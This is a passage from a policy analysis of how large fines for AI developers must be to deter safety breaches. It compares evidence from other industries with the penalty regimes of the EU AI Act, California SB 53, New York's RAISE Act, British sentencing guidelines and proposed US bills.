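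Companies that committed environmental violations, by contrast, lost about as much value as they paid in legal penalties, which suggests little reputational loss. Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly reported this in a study of 478 violations (*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, 2005). The violations had not harmed the companies' customers, who had little reason to leave. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo studied companies penalised by British financial regulators (*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, 2017). They found reputational losses of almost nine times the fine when the misconduct hurt customers or investors, but none when it hurt only other people.

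This matters for the size of an AI penalty. Let L be the business a developer would lose if a regulator proved the breach. The gain rule then becomes:

F > G / p − L

For the skipped evaluation, the penalty must exceed $400 million if L is zero, but only $100 million if L is $300 million. A developer that leaked its customers' data might well lose $300 million in business. A developer that skipped testing whether its model could help someone make biological weapons would mainly endanger people who aren't its customers, and the pollution studies suggest that its customers would mostly stay. Regulators should therefore rely least on reputational losses to deter breaches that create catastrophic risks, which are the main concern of the AI laws.

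### Companies that offend again

Most of the evidence on whether large companies reoffend comes from cartels. In *Recidivism Revealed* (2010), John Connor counted 389 companies that had taken part in more than one international cartel, about 18 percent of those he examined. Some were among the largest firms in their industries. Gregory Werden, Scott Hammond and Belinda Barnett of the US Justice Department replied in *Recidivism Eliminated* (2011) that many of these companies had joined the second cartel before being penalised for the first. They found no company that had joined another cartel after a US conviction since 1999, and gave much of the credit to prison sentences for executives.

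The officials were judging their own department's work, and neither side could count undiscovered cartels. But the officials are right that only offences committed after a penalty show that the penalty failed. If they are also right about prison, the lack of personal liability in the AI laws could matter more than the size of the corporate fine.

Facebook's case fits the stricter definition well. In 2023 the FTC accused the company of also breaking the new order that came with its $5 billion settlement. Meta disputes the accusation. Even if it is correct, the company might have broken more promises without the settlement.

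### BP before and after Deepwater Horizon

In 2005 an explosion at the British oil company BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. BP pleaded guilty to a crime, paid a $50 million fine (about 0.02 percent of a year's revenue) and went on probation. It was still on probation in April 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while drilling a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history.

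The second disaster cost BP about $65 billion, more than a fifth of a year's revenue, mostly for cleanup and compensating victims. The penalties included a $4 billion criminal settlement and a $5.5 billion civil penalty for pollution. BP's shares lost more than half their value within ten weeks, its chief executive left, and the US government barred it from new federal contracts for 16 months. The court also placed it under outside monitors. Johnson's 2017 draft cites research showing that BP's fuel sales and margins fell in the weeks after the spill, so a company can lose business for harming strangers if the harm is vivid enough.

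BP then created a central safety division with the power to intervene in its operations. By its own count, its most serious process safety incidents, such as large leaks and fires, fell from 74 in 2011 to 16 in 2018. Several causes overlap, however. BP also sold tens of billions of dollars in assets, including the Texas City refinery, so it had fewer places where accidents could happen, and regulators tightened the rules on offshore drilling. Even so, two workers died after a fire at a BP refinery in Ohio in 2022.

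The contrast between the $50 million fine and the $65 billion bill suggests that a very large loss can change how a very large company treats safety. But companies could learn from that loss only after the disaster had damaged the Gulf. BP had faced the threat of such a bill before 2010, and the threat did not prevent the blowout. Its managers probably thought a blowout too unlikely to plan for, and AI developers could make the same mistake about a catastrophe that has never happened.

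### Certainty against size

In the simple theory of deterrence, doubling the chance of a sanction has the same effect as doubling its size. The evidence that raising the chance works better is moderate for companies in general and weak for the largest ones.

There is fairly strong evidence that the chance of being caught deters people from crime better than a longer prison sentence does, as Daniel Nagin concluded in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). For companies, small penalties that were actually imposed reduced injuries in many of the workplace studies, while the threat of penalties alone had little clear effect. Schubert and colleagues also describe an American study in which inspections and advisory visits were associated with fewer deaths, but higher average penalties were not.

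*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) looked beyond workplace safety and combined 80 results from 58 studies of corporate crime. It compared laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policies such as inspections, and mixtures of these. Of the single approaches, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and its results were inconsistent. Mixtures consistently deterred both companies and individuals.

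The finding supports combining inspections, advice, fines and orders, but it should be treated with caution. "Corporate crime" covers conduct as different as price fixing and pollution, and all four members of the original team were among those who later warned, in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018), that pooling studies of such a loosely defined subject is problematic. The research group 3ie rates its confidence in Schell-Busey and colleagues' review as "low". The searches for the team's earlier review, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), ended in summer 2012, before the GDPR and its fines existed.

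Almost none of this research tests penalties across the range of sizes that matters for AI, so it can't show that a fine of 3 percent of turnover deters no better than one of 0.3 percent. It also doesn't justify keeping penalties trivial while detection improves. Even if California caught every breach, a $1 million penalty wouldn't deter a developer that stood to gain $100 million from a breach.

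The priority therefore depends on which factor limits deterrence. In California it is the penalty cap. In the EU, the developer with €20 billion in turnover faces a maximum fine of €600 million. Its expected penalty is €150 million if it has a 25 percent chance of paying that fine, but only €30 million if the chance is 5 percent. The Commission would gain more by hiring investigators and imposing substantial fines under the present law than by asking for a higher maximum.

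### How developers have kept their promises so far

Studies of AI developers mostly measure compliance with voluntary promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their promises to the US government, using 30 yes-or-no tests and only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero can mean that a company kept its security measures secret, so the scores measure published evidence better than conduct.

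It is easier to verify whether a developer has published a safety framework than whether it follows one. Of the 20 companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, eight had not done so by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for outside reviews, pointing out that it is often unclear whether developers follow the frameworks they publish.

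*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tracked 710 commitments through 12 revisions of these documents by seven developers. Of the 306 substantive changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. For the eight revisions that developers explained, the explanations did not clearly identify 64 percent of the changes. In one case, Google DeepMind removed an example figure, a doubling of the pace of AI research, from a danger threshold and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

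California's SB 53 made little visible difference to how developers revised their frameworks. Developers failed to clearly identify 60 percent of changes in framework revisions before the law took effect and 67 percent afterwards, while the share of weakened commitments fell slightly, from 78 to 72 percent. Zhu considers these numbers too few to support a causal claim. AI models also did much of the classification, and no second person checked it independently. Still, the pattern illustrates the danger of penalising only departures from a framework, because a developer can avoid the penalty by rewriting its commitments.

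Some developers may not be keeping even their current promises. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework in which it promised to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI then released three models, including GPT-6 Astra, without assigning these tiers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI says it is confident that it complies, and it did assess the models under its separate Preparedness Framework. No authority has ruled on the allegation. If the allegation is correct, the prospect of a $1 million penalty did not get OpenAI to keep a promise that anyone could check by reading the published documents.

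*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about risks, in which the government verifies what developers disclose. The government's ability to verify still needs to be built up, so the law's first year can show only how developers respond to a small penalty with a low chance of detection, not how they would respond to a large penalty or regular inspections.

Evidence from other industries can't fill that gap either. Levine and colleagues could detect a 9 percent fall in injuries because they had hundreds of workplaces and many injuries to count. If a dozen developers had ten serious incidents a year between them, a 9 percent fall would mean about one fewer, which could easily be chance. The harms that matter most may never occur during the study, whether or not the penalty works. Recorded incidents can also rise because developers look harder for them, as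 Anthropic did when it reviewed its old test runs.

The inspected workplaces in California lost no detectable sales by becoming safer, but an AI developer that delays a model for a month may lose customers to a rival. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that rivals can undercut developers that spend money on safety, which puts pressure on every developer to weaken its commitments. A penalty large enough to deter companies in a slower industry could therefore be too small to deter AI developers.

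Regulators could produce better evidence by using the kind of random selection that made the workplace studies possible. Because there are so few developers, they would have to sample test runs or model releases instead of companies. Random checks would rarely catch the worst incidents. Anthropic found three in more than 141,000 runs, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had only about a 2 percent chance of including one. But the same sample could give a good estimate of how often a developer leaves its agents unmonitored, and repeating it after a fine would show whether that rate had changed.

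## Checking for over-deterrence, market exit and relocation

Competition between developers is an argument for larger penalties, but a larger penalty can also stop firms from doing things that are worth doing. Over-deterrence means that firms give up an activity worth more to society than the harm it risks, because they fear a penalty. Let B be the activity's benefit, H its expected harm and p × F the expected penalty. If the firm receives the whole benefit, over-deterrence occurs when:

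H < B < p × F

Suppose a developer finds a flaw in a model that it already sells, but has promised in its safety framework to allow two weeks of outside tests before every update. Releasing the repair at once would prevent $30 million in damage that the developer would have to pay for, but would add $2 million in expected harm because the repair is untested. It would also breach the framework and carry a one in four chance of a $400 million penalty, which is an expected cost of $100 million. The developer therefore waits, and society is $28 million worse off. The harm rule would set the penalty at $8 million, for an expected cost of $2 million, and the developer would release the repair. An exception for urgent repairs would achieve the same result without lowering the penalty for other breaches.

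A vague rule can over-deter even a developer that means to comply. Suppose releasing a model would earn a developer $50 million and create $10 million in expected harm. The developer takes every precaution it thinks the law requires, but sees a 15 percent chance that the regulator will disagree and impose a $400 million penalty. The expected penalty is $60 million, so it cancels a release that would have left society $40 million better off. Now suppose the developer could cut the chance of a penalty to 5 percent by spending $25 million on reports and legal opinions that make nobody safer. It would release the model and expect to keep $5 million after the expected penalty, but society would lose the $25 million spent on paperwork.

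Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that firms tend to take too much care when a rule is slightly vague, but may take too little when it is so vague that extra care does little to reduce their risk of a penalty. Clear guidance helps in both cases, while a lower penalty helps only when firms are taking too much care.

At California's penalty of $1 million per violation, a 15 percent chance of being penalized has an expected cost of $150,000, which is unlikely to stop a developer from releasing any model unless a court counts hundreds of violations. The EU's maximum fines are high enough to over-deter, and its duty to mitigate systemic risk leaves more room for disagreement about whether a developer has complied.

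### Products withheld or delayed in the EU

Companies have often released AI products late in the EU or not at all. The table shows some of the best-known cases.

| Product | What happened | Law behind the delay |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Italy's regulator blocked it for about a month in spring 2023 | Data protection |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Reached the EU in July 2023, about four months after the US | Data protection |
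| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Reached the EU about five months after the US | Digital Markets Act |
| Meta's AI assistant | Reached the EU about 18 months after the US | Data protection |
| Meta's Llama 4 models | Meta left Europe out of the April 2025 release | Meta had blamed data protection law for withholding an earlier Llama model |

Apple said that the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology platforms, might force it to open its devices to competitors in unsafe ways. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) said the link between that concern and the delay was unclear. But Apple's explanation is more believable because it offered the features to European Mac users from October 2024, and the Act's duties covered iPhones and iPads but not Macs. The consumer group BEUC and the privacy group noyb dispute that such delays are a loss. They reply in TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules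 Delay Tech Rollouts* that developers should make products that protect their customers' safety and privacy.

The most systematic evidence comes from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, compared with the US. Meta did so most often, for about 26 percent of its releases in the EU. The study tentatively attributes 56 of 68 cases to regulation, mainly data protection law. Nine others had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

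Companies also blame the AI Act for delays, according to Euronews, but GovAI found no strong evidence that it had caused any. GovAI's study can't show how developers react to the Act's fines, because its data end in May 2026, before the European Commission could impose any.

Comparing Britain with the EU helps to separate the effect of a penalty's size from other causes of delay. Britain kept the EU's data protection rules after Brexit, including a maximum fine of 4 percent of turnover, yet had fewer delays than the EU. GovAI attributes the difference to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the rules apply to language models. Delays also became rarer over time, possibly because that guidance improved. Both findings suggest that unclear rules keep more products off the market than high maximum fines do.

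When enforcement of the AI Act began, some developers seemed to have done too little to comply rather than given up useful work to avoid penalties. Developers must publish a summary of the data used to train each model, but when the research group AIAL checked for these summaries, it could not find them for several recent models (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*).

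US restrictions may now be a greater obstacle for European customers than EU rules. GovAI found no public release that developers delayed or withheld from the EU in the first five months of 2026. In June, US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) described another model that Europeans could not use.

### What the GDPR did to apps and investment

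The GDPR took effect in May 2018. The economists Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel analysed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019 (*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, 2022). They found that the law caused about a third of apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users. The missing new apps mattered more, because nobody can predict which new app will succeed. In the economists' model, the law reduces app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

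Investment also fell. In a 2018 draft of *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared young technology firms in the EU with American ones. After the law took effect, EU firms made about 18 percent fewer deals with investors, and the average deal raised about 40 percent less.

Garrett Johnson, a marketing professor, reviewed this research in *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* (2022) and pointed out that it is hard to find firms the GDPR did not affect. Apps are sold worldwide, so a study may count other changes in the Play Store in 2018 as effects of the law. The investment study would overstate Europe's loss if investors moved money from Europe to America, because the gap between the two would then grow by more than Europe lost. The benefits of privacy are also much harder to measure than the number of apps.

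Neither study separates the effect of threatened fines from that of compliance costs. Both also mostly concern small firms, for which legal fees can be decisive. The revenue test in California and New York exempts such firms from civil penalties, but the EU's Article 101 does not. If the AI Act has effects like the GDPR's, they will probably appear first among smaller AI model developers in Europe.

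### Why moving offices changes little

Safety duties mostly depend on where a developer offers its product. The law firm Cooley notes that the AI Act applies to firms anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, and the Act's 3 percent ceiling on fines is calculated on worldwide turnover. New York's Act covers companies that develop or operate frontier models in the state, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. A developer that moved its headquarters to Texas but still served New York customers would be unlikely to escape it.

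In 2024, OpenAI warned that California's SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that it would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever the developer was based. No frontier developer is known to have moved because of an AI safety law.

To escape the EU's duties, a developer would have to leave the market, which is expensive. If a developer with €20 billion in turnover earns a quarter of it in the EU at a 20 percent profit margin, leaving would cost it €1 billion a year. Even the maximum fine of €600 million every year would cost less. But the ceiling depends on worldwide turnover, while the value of staying depends only on European profit. Let s be the EU's share of turnover, m the profit margin there and p the yearly chance of the maximum fine. Leaving costs less than staying when:

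s < 0.03 × p / m

With a 25 percent chance of being fined and a 20 percent profit margin, a developer would leave the EU if it earned less than 3.75 percent of its total turnover there. The risk of exit is therefore greatest for large firms with little European business. Such a firm could also avoid the fine by complying, so it would leave only if compliance was expensive or the rules were unclear.

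Location matters more for models that a developer doesn't sell. A company that trains and tests a model outside the EU and never releases it may not count as a provider under EU law. California's law covers in-house use, but investigators would struggle to inspect a test site abroad or learn that it existed. OpenAI disclosed the July attack, but a laboratory in a country without reporting duties might never have reported it.

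Models with published weights are another gap. The AI Act partly exempts open models unless they pose systemic risk, in which case all the duties apply. The Brussels research institute CEPS (2026) warns that Chinese open models appear to have weaker safeguards and to be harder for Western regulators to reach. The Commission could fine a developer with no European offices, sales or bank accounts, but it would probably collect nothing. It has more power over European companies that build on that developer's model. Heavy penalties could increase the risk if they pushed customers from supervised models to these open models.

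### Lighter penalties in Asia

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 with a maximum fine of 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no fines. Companies are expected to cooperate with the government, which can investigate and give advice.

China's fines are low, but it still places many restrictions on AI developers because it relies much more on control in advance. Developers must register many public chatbots and submit them for security assessment, and regulators can suspend a service. The generative AI rules of 2023 mostly rely on penalties in other laws. Since January 2026 the maximum fine under the Cybersecurity Law has been 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, although serious misuse of personal data can bring a fine of up to 5 percent of a company's turnover.

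Differences in fines probably matter much less to where developers settle than skilled staff, chips, electricity and investors, though the laws are too new for a proper test. If fines strongly influenced the choice, Seoul and Tokyo would be far more attractive than Paris. A developer based in Tokyo would also face the same European fine for the same European sales as one based in Paris.

### Staying below a threshold

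The $500 million revenue test in California and New York spares start-ups the cost of writing and maintaining a safety framework. It also gives a growing developer a reason to stay just below that threshold. Suppose complying with the duties costs $5 million a year and the developer's profit margin is 20 percent. It would need $25 million in extra revenue to cover that cost, so it would make more profit with $499 million in revenue than with $510 million.

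Firms do respond to such thresholds. In France, many labour-law duties begin at 50 employees, and unusually many firms have 49. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen estimated in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016) that the duties cost as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. But those firms grow slowly. An AI developer whose revenue triples each year would go from $500 million to $525 million in about 16 days, and few such developers would give up their growth to save $5 million.

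Developers can get around a threshold based on training computation. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that the EU's threshold may miss reasoning models, whose abilities depend less on the initial training run. A developer could keep training below the threshold and use more computation each time the model answers a question. Regulators should therefore be able to bring a model under the rules because of what it can do, as the Commission can under the AI Act.

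### Several penalties for one incident

Overlapping penalties can over-deter even if each one is reasonable on its own. If 15 states each impose the $400 million penalty that the harm rule sets for the skipped evaluation, the developer pays $6 billion. The states would avoid this if each counted only the harm to its own residents, or deducted what the developer had already paid elsewhere.

Many authorities are already investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI faces California's lawsuit, the EU's requests for information, the letter from 15 states and a subpoena from Alabama (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which is one of three state regimes compared in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all created in the past two years.

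The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits punishing anyone twice for the same offence. In *bpost* (2022), the European Court of Justice allowed two authorities to fine a company over the same facts if the laws pursue different aims, the company could foresee both fines, the authorities coordinate closely and the total is proportionate. A developer that leaked personal data through an unsafe model could therefore be fined under both the GDPR and the AI Act. The Charter doesn't require the Commission to deduct an American penalty from its own fine, and the court refused to impose that duty in *Showa Denko* (2006), a cartel case.

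American law protects companies even less. The US Supreme Court held in *Hudson v. United States* (1997) that the constitutional ban on double jeopardy covers only criminal punishment, so it doesn't apply to most civil penalties. In *Gamble v. United States* (2019), it confirmed that a state and the federal government can each prosecute the same act. Companies have to rely mainly on limits on excessive fines and on officials' restraint. Since 2018, the Justice Department has told its lawyers to consider the penalties other authorities are already collecting, but that policy doesn't bind the states.

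If 15 states each fined a developer $1 million for the same violation, the total would be only $15 million. Duplicate investigations probably burden developers more than duplicate penalties do, and states could reduce that burden by sharing one set of documents.

### Attempts to override state law

Technology companies and the Trump administration argue that state laws burden developers with conflicting rules and help China. Leading the Future, an industry-funded political group, said New York's original bill would "slow American progress" (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* partly supports the complaint about conflicting rules, finding that states disagree on key definitions and on whom the law should cover. One state's penalty can also change how a developer behaves nationwide, although voters in other states had no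 say in the penalty.

Supporters reply that the two main laws are nearly identical and that Congress has failed to act. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed New York's law, though OpenAI prefers a single federal standard. The argument against heavy penalties is also weaker because both states had already cut the maximum to $1 million for a first violation.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that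 none of these is a statute. EPIC, an American privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to cancel state law.

Lawsuits can still press a state to weaken a law without a ruling. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's Act, and in May, before any court had decided, the state replaced it with a weaker law. xAI has also challenged a California law on disclosing training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime," according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

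Congress has moved away from overriding state laws. A bipartisan House draft in June would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, was narrower and left in place laws that apply to businesses generally, so California could probably have continued its consumer-law case against OpenAI even if SB 53 had been overridden. A November revision would let stronger state laws stand. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that by early December none of the three main frontier AI bills would override such laws.

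The administration has also weakened its own argument for light regulation. Hashim and colleagues report that the administration already controls the release of advanced models in practice and has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, which even SB 53 does not require.

### Telling real exit from a threat

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Meta warned investors in 2022 that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe over data transfers. It stayed after being fined €1.2 billion. But a new agreement between the EU and the US soon allowed the transfers, so it is unclear whether Meta would otherwise have left.

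A regulator should take a warning more seriously if several of these signs are present:

- The developer names the provision that prevents a release and the change that would allow it.
- It withholds only the products that the provision covers.
- Competitors with similar products also stay away.
- Business customers lose access too. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, its European web app came 71 days late but software developers had access at once, so it had not left the market.
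- The product arrives on time in comparable countries without the rule.
- The company has taken steps that are expensive to reverse, such as cancelling contracts or moving staff.
- The warning continues after the vote or court decision that it might have influenced.

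## Pricing one breach under each regime

Applying each regime to the same case shows which differences between them matter. Suppose the developer that skipped a promised evaluation, released its model 30 days early and gained $100 million also failed to report a safety incident. If the chance of a sanction is one in four, only a penalty above $400 million would deter it from skipping the evaluation. That figure is slightly low for the two breaches together because it excludes anything the developer gained by hiding the incident.

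Four developers commit these breaches. One has no revenue, and the others have annual revenues of $600 million, $40 billion and $400 billion. Each gains $100 million, although the gain can only be a higher valuation for the developer with no revenue. The breaches happen in March 2027, when New York's law will be in force. The incident meets every law's definition, and each developer stays silent for 30 days after the deadline. All results are in US dollars, at assumed rates of $1.17 to the euro and $1.33 to the pound.

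### The calculation for each regime

Under the EU's 3 percent ceiling, the $600 million firm could pay up to $18 million, slightly more than the fixed alternative of €15 million ($17.6 million). The developer with no revenue counts as a provider because it has released a model, even if the model is free, so the €15 million limit applies. These figures assume one ceiling for both breaches. Competition law can apply a separate ceiling to each infringement, and using that approach here would double the EU figures.

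In California, departing from the safety framework and failing to report the incident are separate violations. Each carries a penalty of up to $1 million, so the maximum is $2 million. The developer with no revenue owes nothing because the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers.

New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The total could reach $4 million if the unreported incident counts as a later violation, or $2 million if a court treats both as first violations. Large developers must also register with the state by 1 January 2027, through a portal that opened in November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). Operating without a current filing costs $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A month's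 delay would add only $30,000 and the fees.

The bill by Senators Schatz and Warner, introduced in September 2026, would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) reports that Schatz, Warner and Senator Andy Kim tried to force a vote on it. At $250,000 per violation per day, two violations lasting 30 days each would cost up to $15 million. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) also describes the penalty simply as $250,000 per day, which would halve the total. The calculation assumes that the bill would cover all four firms and both breaches.

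The British guideline has more steps. The developer deliberately skipped the evaluation, so culpability is very high. A low likelihood of death puts the harm in category 3, and the number of people at risk moves it up to category 2. Hiding the incident justifies a higher figure within the range. The judge then doubles the result for a very large organisation, as courts have tended to do, and adds the developer's gain from the breach.

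| Step | No revenue | Other three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | £100,000 | £2 million |
| After the increase for hiding the incident | £150,000 | £3 million |
| After the increase for size | £150,000 | £6 million |
| Converted into dollars | $200,000 | $8 million |
| With the $100 million gain added | About $100 million | $108 million |

### What each developer would pay

The British rows give an estimate of the likely fine, because the British law has no cap. The other penalties are legal maximums. The figures in brackets show how long the firm takes to earn the same amount in revenue.

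| Regime | No revenue | $600 million | $40 billion | $400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $17.6 million | $18 million (11 days) | $1.2 billion (11 days) | $12 billion (11 days) |
| California SB 53 | None | $2 million (29 hours) | $2 million (26 minutes) | $2 million (2.6 minutes) |
| New York RAISE Act | None | $4 million (2.4 days) | $4 million (53 minutes) | $4 million (5 minutes) |
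| Schatz–Warner bill | $15 million | $15 million (9 days) | $15 million (3.3 hours) | $15 million (20 minutes) |
| British guideline, without the gain | $200,000 | $8 million (5 days) | $8 million (1.8 hours) | $8 million (11 minutes) |
| British guideline, with the gain | $100 million | $108 million (66 days) | $108 million (24 hours) | $108 million (2.4 hours) |
| Needed to deter | $400 million | $400 million (243 days) | $400 million (3.7 days) | $400 million (8.8 hours) |

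Only the EU's maximum fine reaches $400 million, and only for the two largest firms. A $400 million fine would be a third of the maximum for the $40 billion firm and about 3 percent of the maximum for the $400 billion firm. Reaching that sum would take 400 violations in California, and 134 in New York if every violation after the first counted as a subsequent violation.

A fine at the EU ceiling equals 11 days of sales for each of the three firms with revenue, but it doesn't deter them equally. The $600 million firm faces an expected penalty of at most $4.5 million for a breach that earns it $100 million. A breach can therefore remain very profitable for a small firm even when the penalty is a heavy burden.

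The British result depends almost entirely on whether the judge adds the developer's gain to the fine. If so, the $600 million firm would pay six times the EU maximum. A judge might refuse to count a rise in valuation that nobody had turned into cash, in which case the developer that has no revenue would pay $200,000. Judges could also go well beyond doubling the fine. If one took a year's profit, as the Court of Appeal has suggested for the worst pollution cases, the $40 billion firm would pay $8 billion at a 20 percent profit margin. Such a fine seems unlikely for a breach that hurt nobody.

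### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows which regime has the largest penalty for two of the firms. The British figures include the gain.

| Change | Largest penalty, $600 million firm | Largest penalty, $40 billion firm | Needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | British, $108 million | EU, $1.2 billion | $400 million |
| Each day is a separate violation | New York, $178 million | EU, $1.2 billion | $400 million |
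| Fines at a tenth of the legal maximum | British, $108 million | EU, $120 million | $400 million |
| A parent's $400 billion turnover counts | EU, $12 billion | EU, $12 billion | $400 million |
| Full credit for self-reporting | British, $72 million | British, $72 million | $100 million |
| An 80 percent chance of a sanction | British, $108 million | EU, $1.2 billion | $125 million |

If each day of a breach counts as a separate violation, two violations become 60, and New York's maximum penalty for the $600 million firm exceeds both the EU's and Britain's. Even then, neither state's maximum reaches $400 million.

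If every regime set fines at a tenth of its maximum, the ranking would stay the same, but the EU would no longer deter the $40 billion firm. The $400 billion firm would still pay $1.2 billion, three times the amount needed to deter it. Assuming lower fines may be the most realistic change, since three of the four large EU fines compared earlier were below a tenth of their ceilings.

Group turnover has the largest effect. If the developer with no revenue belonged to a group with $400 billion in turnover, its EU maximum would rise from $17.6 million to $12 billion, provided that Article 101 covers the whole group. The developer would also become subject to California's and New York's penalties, because affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million test, but it would owe at most $2 million and $4 million respectively. The British fine would probably stay the same, since courts there rarely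 consider a parent's resources.

Full credit makes Britain the most severe regime for every firm. Suppose the developer reports both breaches before anyone else finds out, and the American and European authorities waive the whole penalty. The developer keeps its $100 million gain. In Britain, the judge adds the gain to the penalty and then takes up to a third off for a guilty plea, so $108 million becomes $72 million and the developer is $28 million ahead. Because a developer that reports itself is certain to pay, a penalty just above $100 million would be enough to make breaching unprofitable.

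Raising the chance of a sanction to 80 percent doesn't change the ranking, but it lowers the required penalty to $125 million. The EU ceiling would then be high enough for any firm with turnover above about $4.2 billion, instead of $13.3 billion, and the British fine would be only $17 million too low. Reaching the required penalty under California's law would still take 125 violations.

Other bills in Congress would set a much higher daily rate than Schatz and Warner would. PolicyRisk describes a House bill, H.R. 9925, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, or up to $60 million for the two breaches. Penalties for violating an emergency order could reach $10 million per violation per day, with up to ten years in prison for wilful violations. *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a bill that would allow penalties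 of up to $2 million a day, and $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order. At $20 million a day, penalties would reach $400 million in 20 days. But that rate is less than a fifth of the $40 billion firm's daily revenue, so a sufficiently profitable firm could still gain by keeping its models running.

Two Senate bills would set a minimum daily penalty instead of a maximum. One would impose at least $1 million a day for releasing a covered model without complying with a federal evaluation program, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. For a 30-day breach, the developer with no revenue would owe at least $30 million, which is more than the EU ceiling allows, and a court could charge a larger firm more. The other bill would impose at least $100,000 a day for denying the National Security Agency access to a model,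 but only after the developer has had notice and seven days to comply (King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*). A developer could release early, wait for the notice and then give access without paying anything.

### What the comparison leaves out

One developer can owe penalties under several laws. Under the three AI laws already enacted, the $600 million firm could owe at most $24 million in total, 6 percent of the sum needed. The comparison ignores delay, which would raise the sum needed.

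Orders from courts or regulators could cost more than the fines, as in the earlier example of a 30-day halt in sales. For smaller firms, lawsuits under other laws may be the greater threat. If a developer had told customers that the evaluation took place, California could seek up to $2,500 for each misled customer under its consumer law. With 160,000 customers, the total could reach $400 million. People harmed by the model could also claim damages.

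Lost reputation would reduce the penalty needed, but probably not by much where the risk falls mainly on strangers.

### Checks for a penalty clause

A drafter can test any proposed clause by calculating the penalty it would impose for each of these two breaches. Each check below refers to a row in the table of what each developer would pay.

- **Convert the maximum into time.** In the SB 53 row, the largest firm earns the maximum penalty in 2.6 minutes. A board is unlikely to discuss a sum that small.
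- **Try a firm with no revenue.** The SB 53 and RAISE rows give no penalty at all. The EU row avoids this with a fixed sum that applies whatever the turnover.
- **Multiply by the chance of a sanction.** In the EU row, the $600 million firm's maximum of $18 million becomes an expected penalty of $4.5 million, against a gain of $100 million.
- **Count the violations in more than one way.** The RAISE row could be anything from $2 million to $178 million on the same facts. The clause should state the unit for each duty.
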